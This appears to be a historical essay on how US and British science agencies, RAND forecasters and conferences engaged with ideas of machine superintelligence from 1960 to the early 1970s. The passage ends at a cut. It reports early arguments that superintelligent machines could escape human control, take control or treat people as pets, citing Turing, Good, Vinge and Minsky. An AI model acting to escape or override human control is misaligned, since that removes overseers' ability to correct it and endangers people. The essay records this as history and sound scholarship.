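# How government science agencies engaged with machine superintelligence ideas before 2010

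## What superintelligence meant, and how the agencies worked

Superintelligence means any intellect far above the human level. Writers on computing discussed building one from the early 1950s. Between the 1960s and 2009, several science agencies and official advisers, most of them American, hosted, commissioned or paid for work that touched on it. They included NASA, DARPA (the Defense Department's research agency), the US National Academies, and research councils and ministries abroad. There is no known record of any of them building a lasting program on the subject.

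### Terms

In *The Singularity* (2010), published just after the period covered here, the philosopher David Chalmers counts a machine as human-level AI if it is at least as intelligent as an average person. He counts it as superintelligent if it exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. Earlier writers used other terms, such as "ultraintelligent machine", which the statistician I. J. Good used in 1965 for a machine that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities.

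An intelligence explosion is the process that would lead from human-level machines to superintelligent ones. Designing machines is intellectual work. If people design a machine that is better at this work than they are, that machine can design one better than itself, its successor can do the same, and machine intelligence soon far exceeds ours. Chalmers breaks the argument into three premises: there will be AI at the human level, people or machines will soon extend it to AI more intelligent than any human, and that AI will soon lead to superintelligence. He qualifies each premise with "absent defeaters", which covers disasters, a lack of will and deliberate prevention. The argument also assumes that intelligence is a single thing that can be compared between systems, and Chalmers grants that a critic might reject this.

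A related argument concerns speed alone. Suppose computers double in speed with every two years of design work, and the designers are programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. The total, 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on, never exceeds four years. Chalmers points out that physical limits would stop the speedup well before it became infinite, but he thinks human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near those limits. In principle, a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion could each happen without the other.

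The word "singularity" is more ambiguous. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, first used it in print in *Omni* magazine in January 1983, according to his own list, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) gave the idea its best-known form, a point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes the future unpredictable to us. Other people use the word to mean only an intelligence explosion, speed and intelligence literally going to infinity, or, loosely, any technological change fast enough to have unpredictable results. The mathematician John von Neumann had talked of a "singularity" by the 1950s, apparently with only ordinary technical progress in mind. The word's appearance in an agency's document therefore proves little until one checks which sense the writer intended.

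### Possibility and danger

Chalmers separates the claim that superintelligent machines are possible from the claim that they would do harm. The possible consequences he lists include a cure for all known diseases and an end to poverty, but also an arms race of warring machines and the end of the human race.

Writers who agreed that machine superintelligence was possible differed in what they emphasized and when they expected it. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that we should at some stage "expect the machines to take control", a remark that Muehlhauser (2012) includes in a timeline of early arguments in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. Good wrote in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that human survival depends on building such a machine early, provided it is docile enough to tell people how to control it. Vinge listed human extinction among the possible outcomes and did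 not think it was necessarily the worst. Good expected the machine before 2000, and Vinge expected it between 2005 and 2030. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

An official could therefore accept that superintelligence was possible and still see no reason to guard against it, because it seemed valuable or a century away. Officials may also worry about AI for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. For example, a robot weapon that fires at the wrong person is dangerous even if its intelligence is very modest.

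### Who paid and who advised

The United States has no single ministry of science. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) recounts how federal money for computing research came through a collection of agencies, many of them created in response to a crisis. For the first fifteen years after the Second World War, the money came mostly from mission agencies, which fund research to serve an assigned task rather than science in general. The Office of Naval Research, established in 1946, was the main early funder and paid for mathematics, conferences and some of the first computers.

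Secretary of Defense Neil McElroy created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) by directive on February 7, 1958, according to DARPA's *ARPA is born*. The Soviet Union had launched the satellite Sputnik a few months earlier, and ARPA's charge was to prevent similar technological surprises. The agency added "Defense" to its name in 1972, dropped it in 1993 and restored it in 1996, according to DARPA's chronology.

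ARPA opened a computing office in 1962, with the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider as its first head. A program manager, usually an academic on a two-year tour, chose projects without a vote by outside scientists and needed approval only from the heads of the office and the agency. The Office of Naval Research often gave a researcher a small contract first, and ARPA then funded the promising work on a larger scale. One convinced official could therefore secure substantial funding for an unusual idea, but the idea could lose support when that official left, since the National Research Council judged ARPA to be extremely sensitive to its director's personality and vision.

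In 1969, Congress barred the military from funding research without a "direct or apparent relationship" to a specific military function. The rule did not last long, but the National Research Council holds that it and the mood behind it pushed government research toward shorter-term goals for years afterwards.

NASA, also created in response to Sputnik, did more development than research in computing. It built rugged, conservatively designed computers to run spacecraft. Its spending on computing fell quickly after the space program peaked in the late 1960s, and by 1972 only one computing program remained, the ILLIAC IV parallel computer. Spending rose again in the early 1980s, for image processing and structural modeling of aircraft and spacecraft.

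The National Science Foundation (NSF), founded in 1950, has the broader job of supporting the country's science. It relies on peer review, in which other scientists judge each proposal. This worked well for individual researchers but less well for large teams, which ARPA preferred to fund. By 1977 the NSF's computer science section had become the largest federal funder of basic research in the field.

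The National Academy of Sciences is a private body whose charter, signed by President Lincoln on March 3, 1863, obliges it to advise any government department that asks, without compensation, as its *Governing Documents* set out. President Wilson set up its working arm, the National Research Council, to coordinate research for the First World War, and the council became permanent afterward. The Academy and its sister bodies receive no direct federal appropriation, but Congress and federal agencies commission and pay for many of their studies, as the National Academies' *Who We Are* explains. An Academy committee can recommend a program but cannot fund it. An agency may pay for an Academy report without the report being a statement by that agency.

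Other countries divided the work differently. Britain's Science Research Council was a public body that awarded research grants, so its nearest American counterpart was the NSF. In Japan, the Ministry of International Trade and Industry took the lead in computing. It brought companies together to pursue new markets and technologies.

### From a workshop to a budget line

The American supercomputer centers of the 1980s show how an ordinary idea won steady funding. In the 1970s, university scientists had very little access to the fastest computers. No American campus had a CDC 7600, the most advanced scientific computer of the early 1970s.

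In April 1982 a joint committee of the NSF and the Defense Department asked for a workshop on the problem. More than a hundred people met at the foundation on June 21 and 22, and a smaller group of computer designers met in Michigan in August. Peter Lax of New York University, a member of the foundation's governing body, the National Science Board, chaired the panel. By late December the panel had finished its *Report of the Panel on Large Scale Computing in Science and Engineering* (Lax, 1982), which called for a national program with four parts: wider access to supercomputers over fast networks, research on software and algorithms, training, and work on new machines beyond what the market would produce. The panel deliberately left out budget details.

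A later NSF report put the cost at $100 million or more, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists to Receive $200 Million for Four Centers* (1985). In 1983 the foundation asked Congress for only $6 million, to buy scientists time on commercial machines. Meanwhile Larry Smarr, an astrophysicist at the University of Illinois, sent in an unsolicited proposal for a center, and an atomic research company in La Jolla sent another. In 1984 the foundation set up an Office of Advanced Scientific Computing, according to a history by NCSA, the center that grew out of Smarr's proposal. The foundation then asked for $20 million to pay for one center, and Congress provided $40 million. Early in 1985 the foundation announced four centers, with $200 million in funding over five years.

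This took lobbying as well as good arguments. Smarr and the physicist Kenneth Wilson, a Nobel laureate, spent much of 1984 lobbying on Capitol Hill, and Wilson told the Los Angeles Times that Japanese competition had been politically crucial. It also helped that supercomputers were already on sale and that the scientists could name the calculations they were unable to run. Even so, nearly three years passed between the request for a workshop and the announcement.

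After that, the centers had to win continued support. Congress passed the High Performance Computing Act in 1991, which set up a five-year program across several agencies. In 1994 the foundation's board gave the centers a two-year extension while a task force weighed options that included closing them. *Report of the Task Force on the Future of the NSF Supercomputer* (Bement, Kollman and colleagues, 1995) recommended a restructured program, with a new competition for the sites and probably fewer of them.

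The route from study to program could be shorter inside DARPA. The agency commissioned a study of chip design from the RAND Corporation in 1976 and opened a program in 1978. Spending rose from less than $15 million in 1979 to over $93 million in 1982, according to the National Research Council. Ivan Sutherland, one of the study's three authors, had run the agency's computing office in the 1960s, which may have helped.

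### A scale of engagement

"The government looked into it" can describe a speech or a standing office. Five levels of engagement cover most of the cases:

- Hosting a talk. The agency provides an audience, and perhaps a place in a conference volume. It commits very little, and the speaker answers for the content.
- Commissioning a study. The agency picks a question and pays people to work on it for a limited time, but it stays free to ignore the answer. The supercomputer study carried a notice on its cover that Lax's report did not necessarily represent the policies or views of the agencies that sponsored it.
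- Funding research. Grants or contracts go to people who do the work itself. What this reveals about the agency depends on who made the choice, since at ARPA it might have been one manager with two signatures.
- Writing a duty into law. Legislators order an agency to act, and officials can no longer drop the matter when they please. The duty may still be as light as a single report, or run out after a few years.
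- Running a safety program. The agency assigns staff or money, beyond a single report or grant, to keeping highly capable machines under control or beneficial.

An idea need not pass through these levels in order. The supercomputer centers had their money six years before the 1991 act.

The definition of a safety program is deliberately narrow. It excludes a chapter of warnings in a one-off study, a grant that nobody renewed, and any program to make machines more capable, whatever its budget. It also excludes ordinary reliability engineering. The computer on NASA's Saturn V rocket, for example, used triple redundancy, in which three copies of a circuit do the same work and a voting circuit goes with the majority. This protects against a broken part, but not against a machine that works perfectly and reasons better than its operators.

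Lasting programs usually leave records. The supercomputer centers left records of a named office, appropriations, competitions for sites and a review after ten years. An open program of similar size on superintelligent machines should have left similar records, so a search that finds none is evidence that no such program existed, though it could have missed a small or secret effort.

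## The idea takes shape on public money, 1960 to 1971

In the 1960s, governments paid for some of the early work by researchers who expected machines to outthink people. A sponsor can fund a researcher without caring about all of their ideas, so in each case it matters who chose the subject and what the sponsor did with the result.

### Licklider's partnership of people and computers

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, J. C. R. Licklider (1960) proposed that people and computers work together so closely that the pair could think as no human brain had ever thought. He was working at Bolt Beranek and Newman, a private firm in Cambridge, Massachusetts, at the time, but the Air Force Office of Scientific Research had paid for most of the background work. Two years later he became the first head of ARPA's computing office.

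He took the word "symbiosis" from biology, where it means two unlike organisms living in close dependence, such as the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. In his version, people would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, and the computer would do the routine work in between. He supported this with a rough measurement from 1957, when he tracked his own working hours and found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think. He spent hours looking for information, plotting graphs, and converting other researchers' data into a form he could compare. Once that was done, the answer often took seconds.

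Licklider did not expect the partnership to last forever. He pointed to a program that proved theorems in plane geometry at about the pace of Brooklyn high school students and made similar errors, and to others that rivaled people in narrow areas. He thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the brain in most of its functions. To avoid an argument with artificial intelligence enthusiasts, he was willing to concede "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone".

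Licklider was interested in the time before that. A study group examining the Air Force's future research problems had estimated that machines alone would not be able to do much thinking or problem solving of military significance until 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500.

The Air Force estimate is an early sign of official interest in machines that think unaided, but such machines could fall far short of superintelligence. A machine could solve problems of military significance, such as planning the movement of supplies, and still be worse than people at nearly everything else. Licklider reported the group's estimate of when such machines would become useful, but no view on what would happen if they surpassed their users.

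Two remarks in the paper come close to the problem of control. Licklider wrote that people would set the goals and supply the motivations, "at least in the early years". He also noted that programmers give a computer a list of steps, whereas people usually give each other a goal. He expected computers to learn to devise their own procedures for reaching a stated goal, and he called the implications far-reaching. He then turned to programming languages, displays and speech recognition. The paper does not cover who would set the goals after the early years, or how people would keep control of machines that had come to dominate thinking.

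The paper was more useful as a plan for research. A large computer was too fast and too expensive to serve one person, so Licklider wanted many users to share it. He imagined a "thinking center" within 10 or 15 years that would combine a library with shared computing, and then a network of these centers. He also had in mind a military commander who might have no more than ten minutes to make a critical decision.

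At ARPA, from 1962, he funded time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once. The best-known project was Project MAC at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which began in 1963. ARPA money also went to people trying to build thinking machines, including Marvin Minsky, whose artificial intelligence group was part of Project MAC. Congress did not put limits on defense research until several years later.

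This counts as funding research on the scale of engagement. The Air Force paid for Licklider's studies of the partnership between humans and computers, and ARPA gave him the means to build it. Both agencies engaged with his main idea, but there is no known record that either took up machine dominance, which he conceded in passing.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

I. J. Good wrote about what Licklider had left aside. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, he argued for an intelligence explosion in a few sentences, which flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces. He wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, so an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. The first such machine would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good found it curious that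 people so seldom made this point outside science fiction.

The explosion is less certain than he made it sound. A machine that can design a better machine may manage only a slight improvement, and each further improvement may be harder to find than the last. Machine intelligence would then still grow, but it might not explode. The machine is by definition a better designer than any person, but there may be little left for it to discover.

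The condition about docility looks circular. People are to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, so it must already be obedient, or at least honest, before they know how to make it so. Good did not explain in this passage where the docility would come from. He had been more direct in a 1959 lecture, saying that the outcome might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. Muehlhauser lists that lecture as an early statement of the need for human-friendly goals.

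Vinge later objected that Good had captured the runaway process but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. In his view, such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. This challenges the idea that a designer can simply require docility. It does not prove that docility is impossible, since rabbits did not design people the way people design machines.

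Good's proviso is also easy to miss. In another sentence, which Vinge quotes, he called the machine the last invention that people need make, without the proviso. *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, on organism.earth, includes the longer passage but ends the sentence just before the word "provided". A reader who sees only these versions would take Good for a simple optimist. He did want the machine built soon, so an official who accepted his case would have had reason both to fund faster progress and to worry about control.

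Most of the paper is about how to build the machine. Good thought that its designers would need to understand more about the human brain, or human thought, or both. He started from the work of the psychologist Donald Hebb, who had proposed that brain cells that are repeatedly active together form a "cell assembly" that acts as a unit. Good modified this into a theory of smaller subassemblies to explain how a brain physically stores and recalls meaning. An ultraintelligent machine would need some equivalent way to do both. The abstract describes this theory at length and doesn't mention docility or control, so someone who read only the abstract would have expected a paper on memory.

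The paper began as talks that Good gave in October 1962, at a conference on "biocommunications" at the Neuropsychiatric Institute of the University of California, Los Angeles, and in January 1963, at a meeting of electrical engineers. He finished a draft in April 1963 and amended it in May 1964. In the note that records these dates, he thanked Mrs. Euthie Anthony "of IDA" for typing the manuscript. IDA is the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that carries out studies for the US Defense Department. The note fits the usual account that Good worked for IDA in the early 1960s, but a typist's help is weak evidence that the institute was interested in the paper.

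When the paper appeared in 1965, Good held research positions at Trinity College, Oxford, and at the Atlas Computer Laboratory, according to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. The laboratory was a public facility that gave British scientists time on a powerful computer. The Science Research Council took it over the same year.

There is no known record that IDA or the Atlas laboratory asked for the paper or used it. Both employed, or at least supported, the man who wrote it but did not engage with his idea, so neither reaches the lowest level of the scale for this paper. The Neuropsychiatric Institute, part of a state university, does reach that level because it hosted one of the talks.

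### The RAND forecast of 1964

The RAND Corporation, a research institute that did much of its work for the Air Force, came closer to the subject. In 1963, two of its forecasters asked a group of experts a question about superhuman machines, then replaced it with an easier one.

For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) asked experts what they expected over the next ten to fifty years. They approached about 150 people and heard from 82, of whom 35 were RAND staff and 7 were RAND consultants. The largest groups were engineers (20), physical scientists (17), and mathematicians and logicians (14), and 5 respondents were writers. The outside participants who let RAND print their names included Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and William Pickering, the director of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. None of the founders of artificial intelligence research is on that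 list, although others may have taken part anonymously.

The forecast used the Delphi technique, in which experts answer questionnaires separately and see a summary of the group's answers before they reply again. This keeps a persuasive speaker or a famous name from swaying the rest, as might happen around a table. Gordon and Helmer ran six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons. Each panel received four questionnaires, about two months apart:

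- In the opening round, the experts proposed developments that they thought important and feasible.
- In the next, they spread probabilities for each development over a series of time periods. For each expert, Gordon and Helmer worked out the year by which the development had an even chance of having happened.
- In the later rounds, the experts saw where the group agreed. Those who differed gave reasons, and the others could change their estimates in response.

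For each item, the experts gave the year by which they thought it had an even chance of happening. The published date is the median of those years, and the quartiles mark off the middle half of the answers. Each median depends on few people, because a panel returned an average of only 14.5 questionnaires per round.

The automation panel's list included "computing machines becoming the most significant intelligence on earth", which is close to what superintelligence means. The answers were so scattered that the upper quartile was "never". The panel on scientific breakthroughs considered a nearly identical item and agreed that the event would not come for decades, if ever. Gordon and Helmer treated that as settled and did not pursue it further with that panel.

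They suspected that vague wording was causing some of the automation panel's disagreement, so they asked instead about a machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150. In the last round they added that "comprehends" meant only that the machine could respond to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. They also relayed a minority opinion that such a machine would arrive within 20 years, because researchers would have solved problems such as general pattern recognition by then.

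Both panels also dated a direct link between a human brain and a computer, which would extend the person's intelligence. The results were:

| Development | Panel | Median year | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine scoring above 150 on IQ tests, third questionnaire | Automation | 1995 | 1985 to 2025 |
| The same, with the clarified wording, fourth questionnaire | Automation | 1990 | 1984 to 2000 |
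| Direct link between brain and computer | Automation | 2010 | 1985 to 2600 |
| Direct link between brain and computer | Scientific breakthroughs | 2020 | 1990 to never |

The range for the high-IQ machine shrank from 40 years to 16 between the last two rounds. The question also changed between those rounds, so the narrowing should not be credited entirely to the experts persuading each other. Gordon and Helmer cautioned, however, that clearer wording had not generally brought better agreement.

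The median is also only the year by which the panel thought the machine was as likely as not to exist. For events with medians up to 2000, Gordon and Helmer found that the date by which experts were 90 percent confident was about 1.8 times as far away as the median. A median of 1990 was 26 years away in 1964, so on the usual pattern the panel's 90 percent date for the machine would have been about 47 years away, or around 2011.

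The new question was easier to answer, but it was no longer about superintelligence. Fewer than one person in a thousand scores above 150 on an IQ test, but the score is still within the human range. A machine could reach it and still be unable to run a laboratory or design another machine, which would leave it far short of the machine Good described. RAND's experts therefore gave a date for a machine that does very well on IQ tests, and their published forecast has no date for one that outthinks humanity because that item was dropped during the study.

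The brain link, a different route to greater intelligence, surprised Gordon and Helmer. They listed the "actual symbiosis of man and machine" among the ideas they had failed to anticipate, along with the use of computers as colleagues instead of servants or slaves. "Symbiosis" was Licklider's word, but he had meant close cooperation through screens, keyboards and speech, while the panels were estimating the date of a physical connection.

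RAND's forecasters, Gordon and Helmer, used these answers to sketch the world in 2000, when automation would have advanced from menial robots to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". They drew four warnings from the whole exercise, about another major war, unfair distribution of resources, the social effects of automation, and the misuse of genetic engineering and life extension. The automation warning was that machines would take over so much work that most people might become "economically useless", with only the most able needed to manage the economy. Gordon and Helmer assumed that these managers would be human, and none of the four warnings was about losing control of the machines.

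They also searched the other panels' answers for anything that might matter to future weapons. They suggested that the brain link could help soldiers in space combat and speed up tactical decisions, and they found possible military uses for intelligent animals and gravity control. They did not list the high-IQ machine, although it had an earlier forecast date than any of those three and an obvious use in planning. The closest entry is automatic decision-making by managers, which they thought could help direct combat.

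The government paid for the institute where the question could come up, but RAND's own researchers raised it, so the forecast does not quite count as a government-commissioned study. According to RAND's history of its work for the Air Force (RAND 1996), its founders meant it to choose its own subjects as far as possible. Gordon and Helmer said they undertook the project out of curiosity and because RAND needed to think about the distant future, and they named no agency that had ordered it. A notice at the front warned readers not to attribute their views to RAND or its sponsors.

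The Air Force took an interest in the Delphi method. Its Office of Scientific Research, which had supported Licklider, helped organize the publication of a symposium on long-range forecasting. The volume, with acknowledgments by Martino and Oberbeck, opens with a paper on Delphi by Norman Dalkey of RAND. In *Prospects of Technological Progress*, Helmer (1967) again offered forecasts for the year 2000, mainly to illustrate how forecasting itself shapes society. By 1977, *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting* credited the RAND study and similar work at the company TRW with much of the early impetus for futures research. Polling experts remained in use for many years, but as far as the known record shows, the question about the most significant intelligence on earth did not get a similar following.

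### The Byurakan conference of 1971

In September 1971, the Soviet and American academies of sciences sponsored a conference at Byurakan, an observatory in Soviet Armenia, on communication with extraterrestrial intelligence. Minsky, by then one of the best-known researchers in artificial intelligence, took part. The organizers had also hoped to bring Christopher Longuet-Higgins, a British chemist who had moved into machine intelligence research at Edinburgh.

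The conference was mainly concerned with two matters, according to *Debating Drake* (2019), a review of the proceedings: how probable it is that extraterrestrial civilizations exist, and how people might detect or contact them. To organize the discussion of probability, the participants had a formula by the astronomer Frank Drake:

N = R* × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

N is the number of civilizations in our galaxy that can communicate now. R* is the rate at which suitable stars form, fp the fraction of them with planets, and ne the number of habitable planets around each of those stars. The next three terms are the fractions of such planets on which life appears, becomes intelligent, and develops the technology to communicate. L is how long a civilization keeps communicating.

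Superintelligent machines could lengthen L if they outlived the civilization that built them and kept transmitting, or shorten it if they destroyed that civilization and then stopped transmitting. The formula does not require the intelligence to be biological, so a conference on extraterrestrial intelligence was a natural place for an AI researcher, though machine intelligence was not one of the conference's two main subjects.

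The two academies hosted the Byurakan meeting, which puts it at the lowest level of the scale, and the organizers planned for largely informal discussion. Minsky's presence shows that the organizers thought artificial intelligence was relevant to extraterrestrial intelligence, but it isn't evidence that either academy had or wanted a view on superintelligent machines. The astronomer Carl Sagan, who edited the proceedings, led a NASA study group on machine intelligence later in the decade.

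## Official reviews judge AI by its results, 1966 to 1974

By the mid-1960s the US government had paid for about a decade of research on machine translation and several years of work on artificial intelligence (AI), and officials began to check the results. A National Academy committee compared machine translation with human translators, Congress demanded that defense research serve a military purpose, and Britain's Science Research Council had an outsider judge whether AI researchers had achieved what they promised. None of these tests covered where AI might eventually lead, although some of the researchers involved were discussing it elsewhere.

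### ALPAC and machine translation

American agencies wanted to read Soviet science, and computer translation of Russian looked like a practical way to do it. In April 1964 Frederick Seitz, president of the National Academy of Sciences, formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) at the request of the National Science Foundation's director. The foundation, the Defense Department and the CIA had together spent about $20 million on machine translation and related work, and wanted advice on whether to continue.

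In *Language and Machines* (1966), the ALPAC committee first examined whether the government lacked translations, and found no shortage of translators. It then compared the costs of human and machine translation, including the wages of the editors who corrected the computer's output. Georgetown University's project had needed such editors when it tried to produce useful translations in 1962, after eight years of work. The edited text took slightly longer to produce than an ordinary human translation and cost more. Overall, the committee judged machine translation to be slower and less accurate than human translation, and about twice as expensive.

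A news report in *Science* (Nelson, 1967) quoted the committee's verdict that there had been "no machine translation of general scientific text" and that none was "in immediate prospect". The committee used a strict definition that counted only translation done without human help, but the cost comparison also favored human translation over machine translation edited by people.

ALPAC also recommended that the government support computational linguistics as a science, whatever it contributed to practical translation. Sponsors mostly acted on the report's criticism of machine translation. Hutchins (1996) argues in *ALPAC* that the report ended substantial American funding of machine translation for some twenty years and persuaded other scientists that the field was hopeless. Nelson found only a few projects left within months of the report's publication, including those at Georgetown, the University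 of Texas and the CIA, so part of the decline may have come before the report.

A cost comparison suits a product that people already make and sell, but not a machine that would outthink everyone, because there is no existing service to compare it with. Still, ALPAC became a precedent for judging AI. The British review of 1972 cited its finding as the field's most notorious disappointment.

### The Mansfield amendment

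In 1969 Congress applied a different test to military research by requiring that it relate to specific military functions. The rule, one sentence in the act authorizing military procurement for fiscal year 1970, is called the Mansfield amendment after Senator Mike Mansfield of Montana, the Democratic majority leader, who thought civilian agencies should pay for more of the country's basic science. A year later Congress relaxed the rule to require only a "potential relationship" to a military function, in the opinion of the Secretary of Defense.

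Under the amendment's original wording, a manager at ARPA could defend a program that read aerial photographs, since the armed forces already had people doing this. A study of how to control machines more intelligent than their operators would have been harder to defend. Such machines would matter a great deal to the military, but in 1970 they had no specific function because they did not exist. ARPA is not known to have refused such a study, so the amendment can explain only why a manager might have hesitated to propose one.

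### What MIT proposed to ARPA

ARPA continued to fund AI. Marvin Minsky and the mathematician Seymour Papert ran the AI laboratory at MIT, and two of their funding requests show what they offered the agency after the amendment.

Minsky and Papert (1970), in *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, wrote that programs did well by human standards at puzzles and games, but that when a problem required an understanding of space, time or people's desires, "today's programs hardly approach the competence of a small child". Their example was the fable in which a fox flatters a crow into singing so that it drops its meat. To follow the story, a program would need to know what flattery is and why anyone uses it. They guessed that a powerful intelligence could cope with the real world with the equivalent of fewer than a million statements of such knowledge, although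 collecting them would take many years of labor.

In *Proposal to ARPA for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973*, Minsky and Papert (1973) admitted that their earlier proposals had not given a clear picture of the projects or their practical consequences, and promised to be more concrete. They listed milestones and said they would be surprised if any took as much as three years. In the main one, a person would tell a robot in ordinary English that a circuit board probably had a bad diode, and the robot would find the part, check it and replace it. Another robot would make a cup of instant coffee.

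One would expect this kind of change from researchers whose sponsor had to show results. But neither proposal mentions the amendment or contains the word "military". The closest thing to a military use is a contract for logistics planning, described in the 1973 document. ARPA's managers may have written the military justification themselves.

A search of both full texts found no mention of machines surpassing people or any risk from such machines. Some passages discuss machines that improve themselves. In 1970 Minsky and Papert wanted systems organized to allow "the bootstrapping of its intelligence through the effective incorporation of new knowledge". They also expected a threshold beyond which a program could learn by reading, arguing and experimenting.

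The 1973 proposal gives a working example. Gerald Sussman, a graduate student, was writing a program called HACKER that repaired its own code. If its routine for placing one block on another failed because the second block already had something on top, HACKER would write extra code to clear that block first and keep the improved version. Good's intelligence explosion also requires a machine that improves programs, but HACKER was getting better at stacking blocks, not at designing its own successors.

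Minsky and Papert thought the whole task was finite. They estimated that an intelligence had fewer subsystems than an Apollo mission, and they believed their laboratory had already considered a significant fraction of what was needed. The proposal does not discuss what would happen when the work was complete, though an official who took the estimate seriously could have asked. The only danger to a person it describes is a fall, which a vision program might help prevent by warning someone who was too close to the edge of a platform.

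Minsky sounded different in public. In November 1970, a month before the date on the first proposal, *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. He was also quoted as saying that the machine would be a genius a few months later, that its powers would be incalculable soon after that, and that machines might keep people as pets if people were lucky. Minsky later denied making the three-to-eight-year forecast, so the dates are poor evidence of what he believed. But he had already written in a 1967 textbook that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

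Others thought on this scale too. Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* cites the roboticist Hans Moravec as saying that John McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within ten years. A proposal covers a year or so of work, and its authors had good reason to list tasks that the sponsor could check, so the contrast with the MIT proposals doesn't show that anyone hid these views from ARPA.

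### The Lighthill report

Britain's Science Research Council had a growing number of applications for AI research and no agreed view of the field. Its chairman, Brian Flowers, asked Sir James Lighthill, professor of applied mathematics at Cambridge and an expert on fluid flow, to survey it. According to McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, the survey was meant to help the council decide which applications to support. Lighthill spent two months reading and talking to researchers for what became known as the *Lighthill Report* (1973). He finished it in July 1972 and called it a "highly personal view".

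There was also a dispute about equipment. AI researchers at Edinburgh were pressing the council to buy an American computer, the DEC-10, because most of their American colleagues used one. The historian Jon Agar, in *What Is Science For?* (2020), shows that the council steered Lighthill at the outset, so the report was less independent than it appeared. Agar also traces the report's criticisms of AI to a principle Lighthill held throughout his career, that the best research stays close to practical problems.

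Lighthill sorted the field into three categories:

- A, advanced automation: machines that replace people at specific tasks, such as reading print, assembling products or inferring the structure of a chemical.
- B, building robots: machines that imitate human abilities without doing a useful job, such as stacking blocks or playing chess. This work was supposed to be a bridge between categories A and C.
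- C, computer-based research on the central nervous system: computer models that help explain how people and animals see, remember and use language.

He found respectable though disappointing progress in automation and in brain research. He compared automation with conventional engineering, which had set a high standard. A British firm had used conventional methods to build an automatic landing system for aircraft, and had satisfied the authorities that it would fail less than once in ten million landings. He thought Category B had done worst, and that without it there was no single field of AI to fund. He expected the other two categories to separate gradually and join the subjects they served.

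#### The combinatorial explosion

Lighthill's main technical argument was that the number of possibilities a general-purpose program must consider grows explosively as its knowledge grows. Suppose a program is looking for a sequence of steps that leads to a goal, and it has ten choices at each step. There are 10 × 10 × 10, or 1,000, possible sequences of three steps. In general, n choices over r steps give n^r sequences. A machine that could check a million sequences a second would need the following times to check them all:

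| Steps | Sequences | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 million | 1 second |
| 12 | 1 trillion | about 12 days |
| 18 | 1 billion billion | about 32,000 years |

Lighthill thought better hardware would not rescue the field, because a computer a thousand times faster would get only three steps further in the same time.

Programs can avoid this problem by using rules of thumb, or heuristics, to search less. If a heuristic cuts the choices at each step from ten to two, there are only 262,144 sequences of 18 steps, and the same machine checks them in about a quarter of a second. Lighthill accepted that this worked, but he pointed out that the heuristics came from people. The best chess programs played like an experienced amateur at an English county club, using a formula that human players had devised for judging positions. He concluded that the intelligence was human and the computer contributed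 speed and reliability. A general-purpose problem solver seemed to him "as remote as ever".

Donald Michie, who had founded Britain's oldest AI group, at Edinburgh, gave examples of how much the right knowledge can achieve. His *Nature* article *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) described the problem of covering a checkerboard with dominoes after two opposite corners are removed. Trying every arrangement is hopeless on a large board. But each domino covers one black and one white square, and the missing corners are the same color, so 31 dominoes cannot cover the remaining 62 squares. In chemistry, a program called DENDRAL started with 11,428,365 possible structures for one compound. It used chemical theory and mass spectrometer data to reduce them to 22,366, and one further measurement left a single candidate.

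These examples support both men. Knowledge can overcome the combinatorial explosion, but people had supplied that knowledge, and Michie noted that no program could yet invent such a helpful way of seeing a problem. The explosion rules out blind search but not general intelligence, since human brains face the same number of possibilities and avoid searching most of them.

#### A limit on looking ahead

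Able and respected scientists had written to Lighthill that AI was another step in evolution, that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge might arrive in the 1980s, and that machine intelligence might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He didn't name them. His long list of people whose writings, letters or conversation had informed the survey includes I. J. Good, but also Minsky, McCarthy and Michie, so it isn't clear from the list who wrote these letters.

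Lighthill used these predictions as evidence about the people who made them. Earlier forecasts had failed, so he advised readers to compare past promises with performance. He also limited his own discussion of the future to the end of the century, because he considered anything later too uncertain to mention or to use as a basis for "any present research decisions whatever".

This was reasonable advice on grants for the next few years. It also meant that a danger expected in 2020 would be given no weight in 1973, however serious it was or long the preparations might take. Lighthill did not consider whether the council should fund a little precautionary work on such a possibility.

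One remark in Lighthill's survey comes close to the problem of control. He discussed programs that might one day make plans for industry and the economy, and added that it would always be seriously difficult to establish that a program's decisions must be acceptable, but he did not develop the point.

#### The replies and the debate

The council printed four replies with the survey, from researchers who disagreed among themselves:

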